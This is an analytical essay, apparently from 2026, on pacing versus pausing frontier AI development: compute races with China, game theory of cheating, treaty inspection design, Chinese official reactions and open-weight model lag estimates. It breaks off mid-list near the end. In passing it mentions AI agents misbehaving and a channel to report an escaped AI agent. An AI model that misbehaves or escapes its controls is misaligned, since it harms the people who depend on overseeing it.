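Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a slower pace avoided enough of these setbacks, a developer could progress as quickly as by racing, or more quickly.

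The argument is plausible for modest slowdowns but weaker for long ones, since avoiding setbacks of weeks or months cannot make up for a deliberate year-long delay. The evidence also comes mainly from one company. OpenAI might have avoided the same setbacks by testing its agents in better-secured environments, without slowing the rest of its research. And cancelling a release is more certain to delay revenue than research, because a company can keep learning from a model it never sells.

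### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Parrack calculates that if China put half its national compute into research, each leading American company could match that with a small fraction of its own. This result depends on how concentrated Chinese compute already is. If the leading Chinese company holds 70% of the national supply, an American company with 3.5 times as much compute as that company has about two and a half times as much as all of China, and needs only a fifth of it to match the Chinese research effort. If the leading Chinese company holds only a quarter of the national supply, the same American company has slightly less compute than China as a whole and would have to commit more than half of it. Pooling would then be a serious threat, and the antitrust problems that Amodei expects would make it hard for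 American companies to pool their own compute in response.

Export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. Parrack describes the American compute lead as several years long, so it should survive a lapse in enforcement for a while. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC still to be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because only the Dutch company ASML has built the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But smuggling or renting chips can be much quicker than learning to make them. If this doubled the Chinese AI company's compute, the American company's top research speed would fall from 1.9 times its rival's to 1.3 times. An American company that had capped its research compute at twice its rival's old level would then have only as much as its rival. It could raise the cap, but only if someone had noticed the extra Chinese chips and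 the law let it respond quickly.

The United States might also lose the lead by accident, perhaps because it misjudged how close China was. It could then use its idle research capacity to catch up. At 1.9 times China's speed, American companies could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months, and Parrack notes that even at rough parity they could deploy far more AI. But the 1.9 figure assumes equally capable models. A Chinese company in the lead would have better AI researchers as well as a better product, so the American speed advantage would be smaller. If AI were already doing most of the research, the deficit might keep growing. The United States also might not learn in time that it had fallen behind, since a company can keep its best model to itself.

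This last reply is therefore the weakest of the three. It works if AI research still advances steadily enough for a country that falls behind to recover, but Amodei wants to slow down now because that may soon stop being true. Pacing would be safer if the companies kept a margin of several months and agreed in advance what evidence of Chinese progress would make them speed up.

### What a lead is worth

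How much risk leading developers should accept depends on what they would lose by falling behind. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and Bauschard quotes two reasons. The first is that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run safety risks that American companies are working to prevent. The second is that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

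Bauschard, who doubts that a small lead would bring military domination, points out that a country can lead in scientific discovery, robotics, cyber offence or the use of AI in factories, and that different countries may lead in each. China would gain a serious advantage from AI that could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or repair, but a higher place on a general leaderboard would not show that it had such AI. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained military units as well as AI, and a lead in models may disappear with the next release. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* similarly treats a lead of only months as a tie in practice.

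A lead in AI can last, however. A RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI leads to wider use, which pays for further investment and widens the gap with each round. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects access to compute to produce a similar cycle. If they are right, a country that falls behind at the wrong moment may never catch up. Pacing in Parrack's sense lets much of this cycle continue, because companies keep selling AI and reinvesting the proceeds. Alaga and Schuett's pause interrupts more of it, because it also restricts what companies can sell.

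If Bauschard is right that a lead of a few months matters little, the leaders can give up those months more readily than Amodei's rule allows. But Bauschard's scepticism also counts against trying to widen the lead. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders could act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, before a large American advantage became permanent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there would cut off the supply that the American compute advantage depends on.

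## The case for pausing only if China and other major powers join

If the leading companies are only a few months ahead, they can pause for only a few months before others catch up. People who think the safety work will take much longer see little point in a pause by those companies alone. Some of them conclude that a pause is worth having only if every country with a frontier developer takes part and can check on the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but developers elsewhere continued, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

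Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe. That could take decades, so either head start is far too short for them. Anthropic builds frontier models and envisions only a temporary pause, but in June 2026 it arrived at much the same condition.

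### What Anthropic would agree to

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a meaningful pause needs several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped, and they must agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic's offer to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same also assumes that a means of verification exists.

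The offer falls short of a promise, since Anthropic says only what it expects to do and nobody has built the checking systems yet. "Near the frontier" is also vague, so a refusal by one company nine months behind might release Anthropic from the offer. Scientific American found that the company gave few specifics, though Goldstein read the paper as a call for multilateral arms control. Anthropic was clearer about why it would not pause first, arguing that a pause by one company would not start the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

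The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wrote of the same problem: every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Pachocki. As thezvi points out, they asked for help developing those tools, not yet for a change of pace.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the letter's careful wording might reflect the regulatory climate. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials' findings had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its own. The US government could evidently hold up American models, but it had no comparable way to hold up a Chinese one or to find out whether a Chinese company had stopped.

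Amodei wrote in a post on 6 December that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as rating the chances of such a pause "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, "but we should try". He thinks it could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

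In November Amodei had called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. A worldwide pause would address only the first, so the December post looks like a real change of emphasis, although he still doubts that a pause will happen.

Amodei considers a global slowdown from several causes at once more realistic. As in the September plan, democracies would slow their own developers and use chip controls to hold China back, with help from action against distillation and better security at the companies. China would also slow itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control, and the two sides would negotiate some restraint, such as incident hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses. Only the negotiated restraint needs Beijing's agreement.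 Amodei's objection to pausing alone does not extend to every delay. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

### The incentive to cheat

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Whether the American and Chinese governments are in the same position depends on what they think a country would gain by leading alone. The invented scores below show how one government might value each outcome, with higher numbers better.

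| Outcome | If leading alone is a prize | If leading alone is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| It continues while the other pauses | 4 | 2 |
| It pauses while the other continues | 0 | 0 |

When leading alone is a prize, continuing always gains a point, so neither government pauses. Inspections can change that. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the other side then resumes work, so that both are continuing. Cheating is now worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 points for an honest pause once *d* is above one-third. (This assumes that the inspectors catch the cheat before it has gained much. If they are slow, they have to be much more reliable.)

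When leading alone is dangerous, a government has no reason to cheat on a partner that has really paused, but it may still continue if it suspects the partner won't pause. If it thinks the partner will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* and continuing is worth 1 + *p*, so it should pause only if *p* is above one-half. Inspections then serve mainly to reassure each government that the other has paused, which is easier than deterring a government that wants to cheat.

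Anthropic calls the incentive to quietly defect from a pause "enormous", because whoever continues could gain the lead. Scher and colleagues think everybody would lose a race to superintelligence, so the apparent benefit of cheating is illusory. They still want strict inspections, because governments may disagree.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Anthropic says AI is harder to verify because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and because the chips and electricity it needs have many other uses. Detecting that a rival is training a model is difficult, and verifying that it has stopped is more demanding. Countries also took decades to build the earlier inspection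 systems and the trust behind them, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

The missile inspectors could do a lot from outside the gate. At certain former missile plants, they could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray it. Watching the exits of a data centre would be less effective, because a model can be sent out over a cable or used where it is. Power use, heat and network traffic offer some clues from outside, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing access inside. Inspectors might install tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the declared computing jobs to check that the results match. Chips that could report on their own use would make this less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop.

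Larger data centres are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement still requires countries to move every cluster above 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared, monitored sites within 120 days.

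The draft sets its cutoff at 16 H100s because of how long a small cluster takes to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week, but a developer using one to cheat would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

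Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes the small cluster two years would take eight months after one year of progress and nine days after four. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI training more efficient, as well as large training runs. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor their workplaces. That may be feasible, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff by their estimate, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers could still go undetected.

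One assumption in the draft agreement is already out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research that everyday use of them would bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on finding new training. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude agents that had designed every experiment in an AI safety project, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But a data centre with permission to run existing models could now be doing some of the research that the agreement forbids, and inspectors would have to distinguish that research from ordinary customer work.

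### Two founders, and rules for everyone else

The draft agreement would not require every country to sign. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could act only unanimously. Each could also veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. Any training run in the middle band would need on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

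Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. The halt would therefore begin without a model first failing a test. Something like an evaluation-triggered pause would still apply to training runs within the permitted range, since the technical staff could stop a run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

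Countries outside the agreement would first face pressure through trade. Members could buy AI chips from one another under a tracking system, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too. A country that wanted its own AI industry would therefore have a reason to join. Members would be encouraged, but not obliged, to look for dangerous AI work in non-member countries.

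If a country went ahead anyway, members would normally try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft lets them sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. Several rules limit the escalation:

- There must be credible evidence that the country is developing superintelligence or is about to start, and the response must be necessary and proportionate.
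- The attacker must minimise harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime.
- It must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat has gone.
- Other members agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

These rules restrain members better than they protect anyone else. One member can decide alone that the evidence is credible, and the review comes only after the attack. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself. Either could also block a surprise inspection on its own territory, which leaves the other relying on its spies. The country under attack has signed nothing, so it has not agreed to hold back. The draft's precedents include strikes on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons,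 so they are a poor guide to bombing a data centre in Russia, which has them.

A country could also join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it would face the same measures as any other non-member.

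*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, also proposes a worldwide moratorium and borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear treaty is an awkward model for a halt that must cover everyone. It probably kept the number of nuclear-armed countries down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has survived those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues believe it would not survive even one superintelligence built too early, which is why their draft goes as far as military force.

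### The holdout's veto

Requiring everyone to agree gives each country a veto. If eight countries had to join, and each had an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance of getting all eight would be 43%. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had this problem since 1996. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, never have. The United States had stopped its tests in 1992 without waiting for the treaty.

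Anthropic's own precedent, the 1987 missile treaty, was also a partial agreement. It left China free to build the missiles that Washington and Moscow were destroying, and China built many. The treaty still lasted three decades. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it accused Russia of cheating, but American officials also complained that China had never been bound. Partial restraint can evidently last a long time, though a country outside the agreement can help end it.

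Scher and colleagues would start with two countries, so only those two could veto the agreement, but their plan threatens countries that never consented. Neither of the two looks ready to sign. President Trump has rejected calls for a pause because he thinks it would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Waiting is also risky, because every year without an agreement puts more chips in more places, and Scher and colleagues warn that checking how people use them could eventually become impossible.

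The usual answer is that pausing early would remove the best reason for others to join. Under the scores above, this is right if China wants to lead alone. If the United States pauses unconditionally, China gets 3 points for joining and 4 for carrying on, so it carries on. If the United States will pause only when China does, China gets 3 points for joining and 1 for carrying on, so it should join. But if China thinks leading alone is dangerous, it prefers to join in both cases, and the United States loses no bargaining power by pausing first.

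A conditional offer also has to be believable. China must expect the United States to stop if China does, and to notice if China doesn't. Anthropic can promise only that it would stop itself, and nobody can yet promise that the United States would notice a violation. This is a good argument for testing inspection methods before anyone agrees to stop. In the staged version of Scher and colleagues' plan, the two governments try out ways of monitoring chips while they are still negotiating the limits. An American company that let inspectors practise in its data centres would risk some secrets, but it would give up very little of its lead and could still offer to pause later.

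### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not publicly about stopping its development. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists described the new channels as promising but uncertain. By July, the governments were planning to hold their first AI talks of Trump's current term in September, before a visit by President Xi Jinping, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

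Around that visit, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Such a channel comes early in the plan that Scher and colleagues describe, well before inspections or limits on training. It could help one government warn the other about an escaped AI agent, but it would not show whether either had stopped a training run.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, but neither government has published a commitment to pause.

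On 8 December, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's post. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus". She did not mention a pause in the remarks that The News International quoted.

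## How Chinese officials, researchers and companies see the proposals

Chinese officials usually respond to American calls for a slowdown by talking about fearmongering, unfair restrictions and the need for cooperation, and say little about the slowdown itself. Mao Ning's comments in December followed this pattern. Chinese newspapers and academics are more direct. They mainly complain that the plans would hold China back in the name of safety, and that the companies calling for restraint are already ahead.

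### What the government has said

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared. A reporter had asked about the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk for companies to slow frontier development, as Wu and Cao noted in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo wanted all parties to work together, but in the published remarks he didn't say whether anyone should slow down.

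The commerce ministry made its charge of "technological hegemony" on 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows. The charge was therefore not a reply to the essay, although Stan presented it as one. The ministry was answering American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. The ministry had made a similar complaint earlier, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, and neither statement is evidence of what it thinks about a pause.

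### The containment objection

State media were less restrained than the ministries. ABC News reported that a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In the paper's news coverage, Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, and openly hopes to widen the American lead.

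This describes the plan accurately. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he summarised the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Xiang and Amodei disagree about whether these aims contradict each other. Amodei believes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, so he sees holding China back as part of making AI safe. Xiang considers that fear groundless, and without it the controls look like ordinary rivalry.

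Two other researchers focused on commercial motives. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Chinese open models compete with Anthropic on cost and performance. Xiao thinks Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies partly to protect Anthropic's position. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain from making AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is. According to Liu, if governments come to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", its valuation rises and new rivals find it harder to enter the market. Liu also said that people should take long-term risks seriously.

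A few days later, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) added the argument that a slowdown would preserve existing leads. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the slowdown as a way to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University's China Institute said that established companies can afford testing and audits more easily than newcomers can.

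Whether a pause preserves the leaders' advantage depends on who stops. Suppose the best Chinese model is nine months behind the best American one.

- If only the American companies pause, the gap shrinks and the leaders lose ground.
- If everyone pauses at once, the gap stays at nine months for as long as the pause lasts. Chinese developers lose the chance to catch up.
- If the Americans slow to half speed for a year while chip controls cut Chinese developers to a quarter of their usual speed, the gap grows to a year.

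Zhang's argument therefore fails against a pause that binds only the leaders. It is a fair objection to a simultaneous worldwide pause, and a stronger objection to Amodei's package if the controls work as well as he hopes.

The newspaper also cited Anthropic's spending as evidence of bad faith. Anthropic had agreed to deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years. A company expecting a long halt would be unlikely to sign such contracts, but Amodei had proposed pacing, under which training continues. A company also needs computing power to serve its customers and do safety research. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, so its interviews explain the argument well but don't reliably show how many Chinese researchers agree with it.

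### The Fudan commentary

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a more detailed analysis of Anthropic's June proposal for a conditional worldwide pause. The researchers agree with Anthropic that verification is the central difficulty.

The Fudan researchers point to secrecy on the American side, whereas Americans usually worry that China would cheat. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put advanced AI on classified military networks. Chinese inspectors would presumably never see those networks, so Beijing would have to take the Americans' word for what happened there.

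The researchers have two further practical objections. The first is that models now change within months or weeks, so developers could go through several generations while governments negotiated a pause. The second is that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups work on AI, too many for any agreement to cover. The second objection is weaker against a pause limited to frontier models, because a small laboratory cannot train one without enormous computing power. It becomes stronger once someone publishes a frontier model's weights.

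The commentary relies heavily on dates in its account of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, published its pause proposal on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The timing is suggestive, but the releases did not contradict the proposal, which was for a collective pause that depended on other leading developers stopping too. The researchers also treat Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons as part of its branding. Anthropic said the resulting dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, which is some evidence against that interpretation.

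Their point about American intelligence is harder to answer. Citing the Financial Times, they write that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA) to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. They add that the company's two red lines mainly protect people in the United States. Even if Anthropic is sincere about safety, Chinese officials have reason to hesitate when a company that helps the NSA plan cyberattacks asks China to stop building comparable models.

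Most of this case is also made outside China. The researchers quote David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source competitors, and the American AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called Anthropic's evidence a "bait and switch". They conclude that a pause organised by companies won't work unless governments enforce it, and could become another weapon in the competition between countries.

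### What Chinese developers have said

The companies that would have to stop are largely missing from this debate. Neither the Fudan commentary nor the Global Times article on the slowdown quotes anyone from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer. Their views on the 2026 proposals remain unclear and may differ from the newspaper's.

Older statements hint at how Chinese companies might see the proposals. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This resembles the first two steps of an evaluation-triggered pause, except that each company sets its own thresholds and no one else has to stop. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced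 chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Relief from chip controls would presumably interest DeepSeek, but Liang was not offering anything in exchange.

### Terms that might make a pause acceptable

Chinese officials have described the kind of cooperation they want, but they have not linked those terms to a pause. In its September statement, the commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" with Washington based on equality and mutual benefit. President Xi Jinping spoke in July about a "just and equitable" system of global governance, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It supports discussions at the United Nations about an international governing body,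 and opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains.

Amodei's plan fits these terms poorly. Companies in democracies would agree on limits first, and China would then ask to join, or refuse to join, a system that others had designed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats the United States and China more equally, since both would have a veto and send inspectors. But it would let them dictate limits to everyone else and deny chips to countries that refused, which is hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI.

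A United Nations process would give smaller countries a say, but it would probably be slow, and the Fudan researchers already doubt that diplomats can keep up with the technology. Open-weight models are another obstacle. ABC News notes that Xi presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, while Alaga and Schuett's scheme forbids participants from publishing frontier weights. Joining it would mean giving up the open release of frontier models, which Beijing advertises as a contribution to other countries.

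### Do chip controls make China less willing to join?

American companies that slow down while Chinese ones continue will want a way to hold them back. Anthropic says export controls help defend the democracies' lead in computing power, but those controls are the main reason Chinese commentators give for distrusting the plan. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the ABC News report what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

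So far, American restrictions have not stopped China from holding talks on AI. In October Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and it had recently sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington reverse such measures, but also hoped it would "make good use of" the new AI dialogue. The ministry did not make the dialogue conditional on a reversal. This is only weak evidence about China's attitude to a pause, since China would give up far more by stopping its best developers than it does by holding talks.

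The Fudan researchers argue that no state wants to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, because governments now regard AI as essential to national strength. If they are right, China would hesitate to join a pause even if the chip controls were lifted.

Chip controls could make a pause more attractive to China if its leaders expect the controls to widen a nine-month gap to eighteen months, since an agreement would freeze the gap at nine. But if they expect to catch up within a year, the agreement would prevent them from doing so. Their public statements suggest confidence. The commerce ministry credits China's progress to research and investment, and Global Times approvingly cites a prediction by the chief executive of Hugging Face that China could catch up this year. Officials may be less confident in private, but the controls give Washington little leverage if the Chinese government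 expects to overcome them.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, written against Amodei's earlier case for chip controls, argues that two countries have the most reason to agree to a truce when they are nearly level in a race for powerful military technology, because both can then expect to get it at about the same time. On this view, trying to build a large lead destroys the conditions for a deal. Evenly matched countries may find a truce fairer, but they also have more to gain from cheating, since a few months of secret work could put either one ahead. A large American lead makes secret Chinese work less dangerous but gives Beijing more reason to resent the terms.

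### Trading chips for a pause

Washington could offer to relax the export controls if China stops specified training runs and lets inspectors check. President Trump has already allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the US government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). Amodei called the decision a "major mistake". It shows that the controls are negotiable, but the US relaxed them for money, so it isn't evidence of whether China would accept limits on AI development in exchange.

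Such a trade would be difficult to enforce. China could restart training the day after a shipment arrived, and the chips would keep working for years. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering them in instalments. If it promised 100,000 chips in ten equal batches, each following a successful inspection, and China broke the agreement after the third, China would have gained 30,000. Renting China computing power in data centres abroad would be safer for Washington, because the owner can cut off access. China would also take a risk, because a later American president could stop deliveries after Chinese developers had given up months of training. And if only Chinese data centres had to accept inspections, the arrangement would not meet Beijing's demand for equality.

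The Chinese government may also value American chips less than Chinese developers do. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the US government had approved for sale, partly to help domestic chipmakers. If officials want Chinese companies to depend on Chinese chips, they won't give up much to get more American ones.

Amodei's plan would leave the controls out of the bargain. The United States could still offer to restrain its own companies, which would be worth something to Beijing if it fears the technology as well as the competition. In some sign that it does, the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, ABC News reported. However, China could apply such a system domestically without any international pause.

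## How far behind outsiders are and whether to let them catch up

Much of the disagreement over partial pauses is about how far behind the outsiders are. Late-2026 estimates of the lag for the best Chinese open-weight models range from about three to seven months. They differ because they compare different models on different tests.

### How the estimates work

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days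 behind.

A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the outsider releases something better. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. Moonshot presumably kept improving its unreleased models throughout, so its real position must have changed more smoothly than these numbers.

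The gap in cybersecurity looks about twice as long. Barry's October report for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model at the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

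Epoch's figure differs from Raschka's partly because Epoch published a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested that model's hacking ability and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. That puts Moonshot roughly four months behind, or five if measured by the date it published the weights. The result fits the range of four to seven months that AISI reported in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

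The estimated gap also depends on the statistical rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability between January and late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average gap in the same data was six months.

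For a pause that begins with a failed test, the most useful measure is how long outsiders take to acquire the ability that caused the failure. In the one good example, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's model could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could. Other abilities may spread at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

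### Why public scores can mislead

Public scores understate the gap when the leaders don't release their best models. Suppose the public gap is three months and a leader's unreleased model is two months ahead of its public one. The outsider is then five months behind, which is the right figure for planning a pause because evaluators should be testing models before release. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new models makes this problem worse. If other leaders do the same, outsiders will appear to catch up even if the leaders' internal research continues at full speed.

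Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, twice Epoch's average for that period. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's previous model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Raschka's general measure put that model only 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out.

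How close Moonshot appears to be to the leading developers depends on the test. Willison reported that its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That ranking alone suggests Moonshot had almost caught up, but in AISI's hacking tests the model matched one from June.

Older models show the same thing. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Raschka's measure put it 71 days behind, the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that distrusts using a single fixed set of tests to compare models across years, found no open-weight match for GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

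Public scores can overstate the gap too. Outsiders also have unreleased models, and counting from the day a developer publishes a model's weights leaves out any time it was already selling or using the model. A larger problem is that most of these estimates cover only open-weight models. An American company that keeps its weights private, as xAI did with Grok 4, is left out and could be much closer to the frontier. If such a company refused to pause, it might take the lead within weeks.

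### How much of the gap a pause uses up

The effect of a pause on the gap depends on three numbers:

- *G* is the gap at the start, in months of normal frontier progress.
- *P* is the length of the pause in months.
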